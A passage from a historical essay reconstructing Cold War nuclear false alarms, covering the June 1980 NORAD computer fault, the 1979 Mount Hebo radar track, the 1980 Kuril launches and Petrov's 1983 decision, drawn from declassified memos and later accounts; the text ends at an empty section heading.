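The next alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The table combines the Department of Defense memo of 7 June with the accounts by Budura and by Hart and Goldwater. Times are in minutes after the first false missiles appeared on SAC's display, and some are approximate.

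| Minute | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two SLBMs, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sounds the alarm, and its alert crews run to their aircraft and start the engines |
| Soon after | SAC's display clears; crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The NMCC's display begins to show 200 SLBMs |
| 14 | The NMCC opens a Missile Display Conference; its display soon shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
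| 15 | NORAD's command director judges the data false |
| 18 | The last false indications end |
| 24 | The NMCC raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues its formal judgment that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

If Budura was using Greenwich time, his clock times for that night are an hour behind the senators'. The intervals between events agree much better. He and Brown both put SAC's alarm about two minutes after the first false display and the end of the conference at minute 32.

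The sources differ more on what SAC knew when it sounded the alarm. According to the Senate report, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD soon after the count rose, and NORAD answered that it had no indication of SLBM launches. Neither Brown nor Budura mentions this call. If the report's order of events is correct, the controller started the engines after NORAD had told him that it saw no launches.

Neither Brown's memo nor the Senate report mentions the president's airborne command post. A Pentagon fact sheet from 4 June, now held by the National Security Archive, describes the aircraft automatically preparing for an emergency take-off. By the time it had taxied into position, the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold there. The aircraft had taken off in November 1979, as had NORAD's fighters, which stayed on the ground on 3 June.

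The public heard about a much shorter event. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported that both June alerts had lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a memo to the secretary of state from his adviser on political and military affairs, Bartholomew (1980) also gave about three minutes for each alarm. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo sent to Carter on 13 June with suggested answers to questions about the alarms, may help to explain the figure. Brown wrote that the appropriate people recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. That was the time they took to doubt the warning, and ending the 3 June alarm took ten times as long.

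### Three reasons to doubt the screens

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater listed three observations that led to that conclusion.

Most importantly, the sensors had detected nothing. The other three posts received direct feeds from the satellites and PAVE PAWS that bypassed NORAD's multiplexer and computers. According to the Department of Defense memo, the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's missile counts. An officer could see that they disagreed without leaving his seat or making a telephone call. Brown wrote that this made the duty officers aware from the beginning of all three alarms that the warning was probably false.

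This check was weaker for the ICBMs that appeared on SAC's display at minute 6. SAC could see that the satellites had not detected a launch, as they should have if the missiles were real. But the display attributed the missiles to BMEWS, which reported only to NORAD. SAC's officers had to ask NORAD what the radars had detected, preferably by telephone because the data line was in doubt.

The missile counts also did not fit a real attack. They rose from two to 200 within seconds, disappeared, and then returned for a different type of missile. The NMCC's display eventually showed 220 ICBMs that had already hit their targets, although the people in the Pentagon were unharmed.

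The command posts' displays disagreed. While SAC's display showed 200 SLBMs, the other posts' displays showed no attack, and the ANMCC's stayed blank throughout. This was strong evidence of a communications fault, because a real attack would have looked much the same to every post. But nobody could use this evidence until the posts compared their displays, and the conference that allowed all of them to do so did not open until minute 14.

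Two of the three reasons came from the fault's randomness. If the chip had sent every post the same steady, plausible number, the displays would have agreed and looked like an attack. The only contrary evidence would have been that the sensors had detected no missiles. That would probably have been enough to identify a false SLBM attack, because SAC and the Pentagon had the radar data as well. For a false ICBM attack, much would have depended on telephoning NORAD.

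### Why doubt did not end the alarm

For the first 12 minutes, the false missiles threatening the United States appeared only at SAC. The NMCC was responsible for calling conferences, but its screens showed no threat that would prompt one. Budura records that it had briefly seen some missiles classed as non-threatening four minutes before the main alarm. SAC could start its engines without anyone's agreement, so it could act on the first display without involving the other posts. Then the fault moved, and just as one post had reason to relax, new false missiles appeared there or at another post.

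After minute 15 the delay is harder to understand. NORAD's command director had judged the data false about a minute after the conference opened, yet the conference continued for another 17 minutes. According to the Senate report, staff at the four posts spent the time trying to find out where the data came from, although they were all convinced it was wrong. The senators noticed "an air of confusion" at this point.

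The officers knew fairly early that there was no attack, because the evidence had been on the boards since the first minute. But they could not explain what they were seeing, and more time did not help, because the evidence about the fault was inside a machine whose output NORAD had no display to monitor. On 5 June, two days after the alarm, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the display. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that the systems were connected but had apparently not behaved alike, and that the Pentagon did not yet know the trigger.

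At about minute 24, some six minutes after the false indications had ended, the NMCC's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD appears to have switched off its data output to the other posts for most of those six minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that the call was raised to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Brown's memo adds that the NMCC asked for a NORAD assessment at that stage, which suggests that the duty officer wanted a formal answer from NORAD's commander.

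Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the June alarms from the declassified documents, finds this explanation much too generous. The senators' own account of the procedures supports him. A Missile Display Conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data show a threat, so the commander could have reached the same conclusion in that lower-level conference.

Raising the level to a Threat Assessment Conference also automatically set off measures to protect the command system, so the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. The National Security Archive calls the reasons for that launch mysterious, but Brown and the senators both attribute it to the conference. The aircraft stayed up for several hours. Two minutes after it took off, according to Budura, the Atlantic Command mistakenly reported SLBM indications of its own. The conference also brought in Odom at the White House,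 which probably led to the story of Brzezinski's nighttime telephone call.

NORAD's formal judgment came at about minute 29. Counting from the first false missiles, the June alarm took about 15 minutes to resolve if the command director's verdict is treated as authoritative, and about 29 if only the formal judgment counts. The November alarm was resolved in six to eight minutes, although it showed a far more coherent attack. Even 15 minutes is too long for an attack by submarines close to the coast, whose first missiles could have landed between minutes 5 and 10.

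### 6 June: the same fault, and the engines again

After 3 June, NORAD analysed its recordings and installed what Budura calls a software trap to recognise the error if it came back. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration. According to the Senate report, it hoped to reproduce the false data and find their source.

On the afternoon of 6 June it succeeded. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and a few seconds later the NMCC's showed six missiles and the ANMCC's 2,020. The trap did not stop the messages. After two minutes SAC sounded its alarm and crews started their engines again, while the NMCC opened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" a minute and a half later, and the conference ended at minute 4. False indications continued until minute 14, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17. (The senators start this alarm at 3:38 p.m. and Budura at 3:49, again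 with no effect on the intervals.)

GAO lists 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences, probably by mistake. Brown and Budura record only the lower-level conference. In a White House memo that day, Odom told Brzezinski that the alarm had stayed below the level of a threat assessment call and that the president's airborne command post had not moved.

NORAD reached its judgment in about three and a half minutes this time, instead of 29. The officers had seen the same fault three days earlier. They also had Voice Tell, a special watch condition that the Pentagon had announced in its fact sheet of 4 June, which kept a secure telephone connection open between the NMCC, SAC and NORAD. An officer who saw strange numbers could immediately ask what the others were seeing.

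SAC alerted its crews anyway, because its standing instruction required an alert on any indication of attack. Brown defended the rule in his memo of 13 June. In the 1950s and 1960s, he explained, SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it relied on warning to get them off the ground in time, so it had to raise their alert status at every warning, however unlikely the warning might later seem. Even some Soviet test launches lasted long enough, or looked unusual enough, for SAC to alert crews or start engines.

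That argument works for an unexpected warning but is weaker for 6 June, when NORAD was deliberately trying to recreate a false attack on lines that still ran to SAC. Neither the Senate report nor Brown's memo says whether NORAD had told SAC what it was doing. Brown's memo to Carter doesn't mention that the third alarm occurred during an attempt to reproduce the second. It describes only "a similar error" that the corrective software had failed to identify immediately.

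NORAD did not yet have a separate test facility. The one it had ordered after the November alarm reached its first operational milestone on 29 September 1980. But a duplicate system in Colorado Springs would not have contained the same bad chip, so NORAD might still have needed the original equipment to find the fault. Before testing on that equipment, it could have warned the other posts or disconnected their displays.

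### Judgment and checklists

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked properly. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". Podvig, by contrast, argues that the officers gave too much weight to a display of random numbers when satellites and radars showed no attack, and that they let checklists override their judgment too easily. In his view, the NMCC did not need to open a conference on either day. The checklists apparently had no entry for a display that nobody trusted or could explain, and the officers did not feel able to add one on the spot.

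His criticism of the Threat Assessment Conference is persuasive, but his criticism of the two Missile Display Conferences is much less so. The command posts held Missile Display Conferences several times a day, with little disruption. A conference was also the quickest way for the four posts to discover that they were seeing different numbers. On 3 June, a conference at minute 2 would have been more useful than one at minute 14.

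The engine starts are mixed evidence of human judgment. The controller at SAC was following a rule written for situations in which he had doubts and no time to settle them, and he used no judgment because the rule required none. But on 3 June SAC's commander ordered the engines off again within minutes. When 2,020 ICBMs then appeared on SAC's display, the crews stayed in their aircraft, and neither Brown nor the senators record that they restarted the engines. Following the rule literally would seem to require a restart, so somebody at SAC had probably stopped believing the display.

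Podvig thinks SAC waited unreasonably long on 6 June, standing down 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Budura's chronology makes the delay look less arbitrary, because the false numbers kept appearing for ten of those minutes. It also supports Podvig's larger point, since SAC already had NORAD's verdict and could confirm it by telephone, but still kept its crews in their aircraft until the numbers stopped.

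Still, nothing in either alarm suggests that a false display could have led anyone beyond these first steps. Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in any decision to retaliate. Nobody called a Missile Attack Conference, and, as Brown stressed to Carter, the engine starts were reversible. Steps with higher stakes required more people to agree, and officers had plenty of room for judgment about starting a war, though hardly any about alerting the bomber crews.

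### A real attack after a false one

It is harder to answer the senators' question whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data.

On 3 June, a real launch at minute 10 or 20 would have appeared on the satellite displays at all four posts. The officers had been using those displays to dismiss the false missiles, so someone should have noticed a change. But by then they had spent some minutes concluding that the missiles on their boards were not real, and they were busy looking for a fault. They would have had to change their minds within the few minutes that an SLBM attack allows. If NORAD did switch off its output between about minutes 18 and 24, it could have relayed a BMEWS warning only by voice during that time.

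Brown had a more general version of the same worry, and told Carter on 7 June that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Guarding against that can conflict with guarding against overreaction. Training officers to be more sceptical of the display makes them slower to believe a real warning. SAC's old rule was crude, but it protected the bombers if officers wrongly doubted a warning.

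The senators also recommended keeping NORAD's responsibility for deciding whether the country was under attack separate from SAC's responsibility for responding. None of the officials they asked thought one command should do both, though there had been little formal study of the question. The events of June 1980 give some support to the recommendation, because SAC raised its alert twice over false missile warnings that NORAD's staff never saw.

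### What NORAD and SAC changed

NORAD's immediate remedy was to stop using the suspect equipment. From 6 June it ran its warnings through a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which gave every command post the same information. The price, according to the Department of Defense memo, was that NORAD lost some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. The other repairs took longer:

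- **Line checks.** NORAD replaced the imitation attack reports with ordinary communications test messages, which contained no missile counts.
- **Outgoing messages.** NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. GAO reports that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.
- **Error checking.** New software traced each message through every stage of preparation, to confirm that what went out matched what had gone in. Consultants also helped add a cyclic redundancy check, a calculation on the contents of a message that reveals whether any digits have changed on the way.
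- **Wiring.** Air Force technicians audited more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires, and corrected mistakes both in the wiring and in its documentation.
- **Bomber alerts.** Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers and tankers.

Replacing the line-check message removed the weakness that had let a broken chip produce a false attack warning, and it would have guarded against the same error whichever chip failed next. The display of outgoing messages let NORAD see what the recipients saw. But only the new instruction to SAC would have kept the crews from starting their engines if another false message had got through. In Budura's account, which is stricter than the senators', SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly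 from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater had called the old engine starts prudent but listed the new instruction among the more significant corrections. These positions don't really conflict, because comparing two displays on the same board takes seconds. Once officers have to wait for NORAD's level of confidence, however, the bombers depend on how quickly NORAD decides.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued interim procedures to all the commands involved. Within days the Joint Staff's director of operations had to clarify them in a message and then hold a conference call on 13 June to make sure everyone understood. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report partly declassified in January 2025, records the call, but the procedures remain secret.

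The senators thought the government's rules for buying computers were also a problem. NORAD had conceived its system in 1968 and brought it into use in 1979, under rules that also covered payroll computers. The senators wanted to exempt the warning system from those rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms, and saw no need for an exemption.

### Brown's warning

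In a memo on 7 June, Brown told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with a minimum of publicity. The public answers he suggested six days later were much more confident. In them, he expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and claimed that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The three alarms could not support so strong a claim, because in each one the officers had working sensors to contradict the computer and never had to identify a false alert without them.

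Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko also raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin raised them with Secretary of State Edmund Muskie on 16 June. Muskie answered that false signals could not create a danger of war, because acting on them required human judgment.

A few days after the third alarm, Odom sent Brzezinski a memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, asking for an outside commission because he thought critics would not accept an internal Pentagon review. He also thought the country needed forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Such forces and communications would have made the next false alarm less dangerous even if the officers on duty misunderstood it.

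In July, Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, suggested that a White House study of the chances of accidental nuclear war might help politically. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, noted that the Pentagon had already done a large study of the matter and briefed Congress and the press.

Brown was more modest in his July memo to Carter than in his public answers. He asked the president to be prepared for the possibility that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert", and said they would have to keep trusting the people who read the warnings. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer cited by the National Security Archive, failures in the warning system continued after 1980 but did not set off any alert measures.

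## October 1979 and March 1980: real objects read as possible attacks

According to the official account, the Threat Assessment Conferences of October 1979 and March 1980 began after sensors detected real objects, and officers had to work out what each object was or where it would come down. In the conferences of November 1979 and June 1980, officers could instead check a false display against satellites and radars that had detected nothing.

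### Four or five minutes off Oregon

The October alarm came from an old radar on Mount Hebo, near the Oregon coast. The Air Force had first used it to measure aircraft altitude. According to FortWiki's online history, *Mount Hebo Air Force Station*, the Air Force chose the contractor Avco in 1965 to convert seven such radars to detect SLBMs. The converted system, the FSS-7, became fully operational only in 1971, after years of testing. By October 1979 the rest of the station had closed, and a detachment of the 14th Missile Warning Squadron kept the radar running.

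At 4 a.m. Washington time on 3 October, the NMCC put Odom on the conference call. Mount Hebo was reporting, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would come down 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski later that day that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". (The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) places the launch itself off Oregon, but Odom's memo gives only the point of impact.)

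A missile predicted to fall into the open sea could still be part of an attack, however unlikely, because an early impact prediction can be badly wrong and one missile might be the first of several. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, a missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America or the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast. Mount Hebo's predicted impact was 50 nautical miles outside that area, so if the prediction was off by a modest amount, the missile could have landed inside it.

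A Soviet submarine could also plausibly have been close to the coast. In January 1979, *Weekly Report* (Odom, 1979) described a disagreement between two senior commanders about Soviet missile submarines patrolling close in. General Ellis of SAC saw a danger of surprise attack, but Admiral Train, who commanded in the Atlantic, thought it would be more alarming if the two or three submarines off the East Coast disappeared.

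The duty officer at the NMCC considered starting a NUCFLASH conference, an emergency call about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained missile launch or nuclear explosion. The call would have included Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

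Odom did not record when the call ended. He joined the March 1980 conference within a minute of its start. If he was as quick in October and four or five minutes then remained, the officers settled the matter about five or six minutes into the conference, around when the missile should have been landing. The radar's first report came before the conference, so the officers took longer than that in total. Very little of this was public for decades. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* listed the October conference but reported no public information on what anyone had done about it, and the government cleared Odom's memo for release only in 2013.

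The missing confirmation was weaker evidence against an attack than the blank radars of November. FortWiki's *SLBM Detection Systems* lists two other West Coast radars, at Mill Valley and Mount Laguna in California, the nearer some 800 km south of Mount Hebo. An attack with hundreds of SLBMs should have appeared on all three radars, but only one might have had a good view of a single missile off Oregon. All three were also the same model, so even a second radar's report would not have satisfied dual phenomenology.

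The infrared satellites should have offered a better check, because a spent rocket body falling out of orbit has no burning motor to detect. Odom's memo does not mention the satellites, so it is unclear whether they played any part in the decision. If they detected nothing, NORAD evidently did not consider that enough reason to dismiss a radar track it believed to be sound.

### What the "high confidence" was in

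The confidence Odom heard was probably confidence in the equipment. At these conferences NORAD reported its confidence in the warning system separately from its assessment of the threat, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows for two smaller incidents the following March. Under procedures from 1977, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have immediately turned the call into a Missile Attack Conference. That did not happen in October, so NORAD presumably did not judge an attack likely.

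A radar can work perfectly and still track something harmless. Odom knew this because, a few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar in North Dakota had reported a track with high confidence. He told Brzezinski that the report was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit.

### A rocket body, probably

The official cause of the October alarm is less certain than later summaries suggest. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A decaying Soviet space object was one possibility, but further investigation had made it look less probable, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from SLBMs. Odom thought the reason for the track might "remain indefinitely uncertain".

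A year later, Hart and Goldwater stated without qualification that the radar had picked up a rocket body in a low orbit close to decay and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. They did not explain what had changed since Odom's memo. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also describes an incoming space object.

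Their version is still more likely. They had a year of further investigation, and the PARCS track shows that a decaying object could produce a high-confidence report on another radar. The mistake is also plausible because a computer can extend a short track forwards to an impact and backwards to a launch, even if the object has been in orbit for months. The object's speed should distinguish it from a missile, since anything in low orbit moves at nearly 8 km per second, much faster than an SLBM of that period. But a radar that measured speed poorly, or tracked the object only briefly, might not detect the difference.

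Odom called the radar an old system, known as the "Fuzzy-7", that PAVE PAWS would replace. According to Buckley Space Force Base, the Air Force finished building the PAVE PAWS radar at Beale, in California, that same month and began initial operation in August 1980. Mount Hebo's radar stopped operating in September.

### The launches from the Kurils

In March 1980, sensors detected SLBMs that a Soviet crew had fired from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The only question was where the missiles were going.

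Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that launches from there were not unusual, but this time the area where one missile might land, its "fan", included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. on 14 March, Washington time. At 9:32 the NMCC convened the conference and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later because NORAD had established that the missiles' impact was in Kamchatka, the Soviet peninsula at the northern end of the Kuril chain.

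Hart and Goldwater date the event to 15 March, which was already the date in Greenwich. They also count four missiles, which NATO called SS-N-6s, while Odom mentions only two. Perhaps the crew fired the others before or after the call, but neither source mentions this. The discrepancy doesn't change the cause of the alarm, which was one missile's fan.

Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent. He also wrote that they quickly sorted out "anomalies" in the computer displays, but he did not describe them. One anomaly may have been that the fan extended beyond the missile's range. An SS-N-6 could fly about 3,000 km at most, and Oregon is some 6,000 km from the Kurils. The western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain was well within range, so identifying the missile would have ruled out Oregon but not Alaska.

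### How an impact prediction narrows

A ballistic missile's landing point depends mainly on its position, speed and direction when its motor stops. After that, it coasts under gravity until it re-enters the atmosphere. While the motor is burning, the missile's speed and direction keep changing. Satellites can detect the flame and estimate where the missile started and roughly where it is heading, but they cannot determine how much longer the motor will burn.

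The possible landing points therefore form a long wedge, which is wide because the heading is uncertain and long because the final speed is too. The shortest route from the Kurils to Alaska or Oregon starts north-east, and the route to Kamchatka starts in roughly the same direction, so the first minutes of a short training flight could look much like the beginning of a longer one.

Once the motor stops, the wedge shortens because the missile can gain no more speed from it. Radar then reduces the remaining uncertainty by measuring the missile's position again and again. A simplified calculation shows why this takes time. On a flat Earth without air, a missile fired for maximum range travels a distance

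*R* = *v*² / *g*

where *v* is its speed when the motor stops and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1 percent in the speed produces an error of about 2 percent in the range.

If a radar can fix each position to within 1 km along the missile's path, two fixes taken ten seconds apart leave the speed uncertain by about 140 metres per second. For a missile with a range of 3,000 km, that makes the predicted impact point uncertain by about 150 km. With fixes a minute apart, the uncertainty falls to about 25 km. Real radars take many fixes and their computers use better equations, but they still need a long enough stretch of track, and a faster computer would not remove the wait for it.

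According to the 2011 instruction, the first warning of a regional missile gives an estimated time to impact and an estimated impact point or area at risk. Operators send refined figures as they become available.

No published account identifies the sensor that placed the March missiles in Kamchatka. Hart and Goldwater's list of American warning sensors includes the Cobra Dane radar on Shemya, in the western Aleutians, which was in a good position to track them. Kamchatka is so close to the Kurils that the missiles may have landed, or nearly landed, by the time the conference ended.

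### What officers could know without waiting

Some false alarms gave the people on duty a reason for doubt. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at PARCS led to a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explained that an attack was very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. It would detect ICBMs only near the end of their flight, long after the satellites and northern radars should have reported them. Mount Hebo's place in the sequence gave much less reassurance, because a coastal radar would be among the first sensors to detect an SLBM.

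The smaller incidents of March 1980 were easier still. On 5 March, during a test of the West Coast PAVE PAWS radar, which was not yet in operation, the radar's computer took a simulated target for a real one. NORAD called a Missile Display Conference about a minute after the simulation tape had started. The next day, during a test involving a warning satellite, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. (The Joint Chiefs' account blames the operator, while an accompanying Pentagon memo blames the order he received.)

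Staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. NORAD had told participants about the 6 March test 72 hours in advance, turned on warning lights and kept a voice line open. Less than four months after Brown assured Carter that this could not recur, test data had twice gone out as real, but this time people knew a test was under way.

In October 1979 and on 14 March 1980, nobody had equivalent information. An accurate list of objects about to fall from orbit might have explained the Mount Hebo track, and advance notice of the Soviet exercise might have explained the Kuril launches. Neither would have been conclusive, because air resistance makes it hard to predict exactly when an object will come down, and a government planning an attack could announce an exercise first. Russian officers similarly had to wait for more tracking in 1995, when their radar detected a Norwegian research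 rocket.

Waiting helped in both cases, unlike in June 1980, when the evidence against the display was available from the first minute. But for an SLBM close to the coast, waiting could use up the whole decision window. The October call became safe to dismiss largely because the predicted impact time was passing, and a leader who needed that proof could not have retaliated before the first warhead landed. The small number of missiles made waiting easier to justify, since one missile, or even four, could not have destroyed the American nuclear force.

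Better communications would not have solved this. Odom wrote that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but they would then have had "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

The alarm came two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, and Odom told Brzezinski that his account was background for another memo on the plan. Five days later he argued for withdrawing the option in the White House's *Launch From Under Attack* (1979). He cited the weakness of the sensors and a "high probability" that the enemy would attack and disable the warning system itself, whereas the officers at Mount Hebo could count on their radar to keep working while they waited.

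## September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched an ICBM from Montana, and then four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Newspapers and films later called him the man who saved the world.

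Like the Mount Hebo alarm, this one began when a sensor detected something real, probably sunlight reflected off high clouds. But Petrov had less to check it against than American officers usually did, because no other Soviet sensor could reliably detect a missile so soon after launch. Most of what is known about his decision comes from interviews he gave a decade or more later.

### How Oko looked for missiles

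American warning satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth. The Soviet system, Oko ("eye"), watched the Earth's edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that this view was meant to reduce false alarms. Few natural sources of light appear against empty space, and sunlight reflected from cloud or snow near the Earth's edge passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it.

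Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes the orbits of the Oko satellites. Each satellite climbed to about 39,700 km, dropped to about 600 km on the other side of the Earth, and made two circuits a day. Oko's sensors could not pick out a missile's flame against the ground, so a satellite had to view the missile against space. To do this, it had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the motor of an American Minuteman ICBM burns out. A satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day, so the Soviet Union needed at least four to watch the American missile fields continuously.

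Western analysts usually attribute this arrangement to poor Soviet sensors. Podvig thinks other reasons mattered about as much. The Soviet military wanted Oko to detect only ICBMs launched from American territory, because it did not consider SLBMs alone a serious threat to its strategic forces. A geostationary satellite looking straight down on the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. Early Soviet satellites also lasted only about two years, so replacing them in that orbit would have been expensive.

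### How sunlight could pass for a launch

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out the likely cause of the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was lined up with Malmstrom Air Force Base and the sun at the moment of the alarm, when it was midnight in Moscow but afternoon in Montana.

Any scattered clouds high above the base would have been above most of the air that was supposed to absorb reflected sunlight. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, so only a little reaches any one point, but near the autumn equinox the angles allowed them to act more like mirrors and concentrate the light on the satellite. On an infrared sensor, this light could look like the hot gas behind a missile. As different clouds began to reflect the light, the computer counted new launches. The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out,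 but in this alignment it let far more in.

Forden and colleagues present the cloud explanation as a guess. They support it by noting that in 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a warning satellite over the Atlantic, where it could view the missile fields from another angle. This evidence is limited because, by Podvig's account, Moscow had registered the position with the international telecommunication authorities in 1981, so the plan to put a warning satellite there predated the alarm. Better support comes from the official inquiry, which reportedly found that Oko's software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). If so, sunlight alone did not cause the alarm, because a better program might have rejected the signal.

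The designers planned for several satellites to watch the same area at once, partly so that sunlight or reflections from clouds would not blind them all at the same time. They may have expected glare to hide a missile and thought less about whether it could be mistaken for one.

### Less than a year in service

The Soviet military formally accepted Oko in December 1982, so September 1983 was its first autumn equinox in full service. Seven satellites were working. (Forden and colleagues say nine, but that was the number in the design, and Oko did not reach it until 1987.)

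The satellites had a poor record. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up that way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. According to Podvig's list of launches, one satellite failed to reach its working orbit in July 1983, and another destroyed itself in August, the month before the alarm.

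Petrov knew more about these problems than an ordinary duty officer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes him as deputy head of the department responsible for Oko's combat algorithms. He spent most of his time refining the software and took regular 12-hour shifts in the control centre to keep up with the system. Chatham House adds that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks and was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. Blair, who met him several times, thought Petrov had not been trained to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

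### The night of 26 September

The computer first reported a single launch from Malmstrom. Within a few minutes it had reported five, enough for the system to issue a "missile attack" warning. The console showed a reliability figure of 3, the highest available. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

The operators could also check the alarm visually. Besides its main infrared telescope, each satellite carried smaller ones that sent a wide-angle picture to monitors on the ground. According to Podvig, operators watching these monitors did not see the launches that the computer had reported.

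Chatham House instead writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The difference matters because only a clear picture with no flame in it would be evidence against a launch. Podvig's version is more plausible, since Oko was designed to detect missiles after they had climbed 8 to 16 km, above most cloud. Chatham House also reports that readings from other satellites matched the first warning. If they did, the sunlight explanation is less likely, because a second satellite in a different place would be unlikely to catch the same mirror-like reflection. Russia Matters traces the alarm to Cosmos 1382 alone, which fits the sunlight explanation much better.

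The times are all approximate, and most rest on Petrov's memory.

| Minutes after the first alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The computer reports one launch |
| Within a few minutes | It reports four more |
| About 2 to 5 | Petrov reports a false alarm |
| About 15 | Radars could first have detected real missiles |
| 23 or slightly later | Petrov is sure that there is no attack |
| About 30 | Real missiles would have landed |

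Petrov told the news agency TASS that he had called his command two minutes later and said the computer had failed. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Moscow policy institute PIR Center, quotes the interview. If he was counting the two minutes from the first alarm, he may have called before the computer had reported all five missiles. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he suspected a false alarm from the start and kept to that view as the other four missiles appeared.

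Russia Matters reports that Petrov had ten minutes to decide, so by that figure he used half the time or less. Nobody has published when the command posts above him reached their own decision, so how long the alarm took to resolve is unknown.

### "Only five missiles"

Petrov later said he judged the alarm false mainly because it showed so few missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

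Petrov's assumption that a real attack would be massive was a belief about the enemy and had no bearing on whether the satellite had detected a flame. It would have misled him if the attack had been real but small. The United States might have sent a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership before the main salvo, or an American crew might have launched some without authority. The argument also took time to become convincing. When the computer had reported only one missile, Petrov could not know whether hundreds would follow. After some minutes with the count still at five, a massive strike looked much less likely.

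Petrov was also lucky that the error was small. Forden suggests that if the reflections had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. Either way, Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm would then have been a reason to believe it.

Petrov also believed that the Americans would not launch a surprise attack. According to Chatham House, many Soviet officials feared exactly that in 1983. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of an American first strike since 1981, under an operation called RYaN. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington had worsened further. Another officer who had read the same news could have found the warning more credible. Petrov's belief would have misled him in any surprise attack, whatever its size.

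### What he knew about the machine

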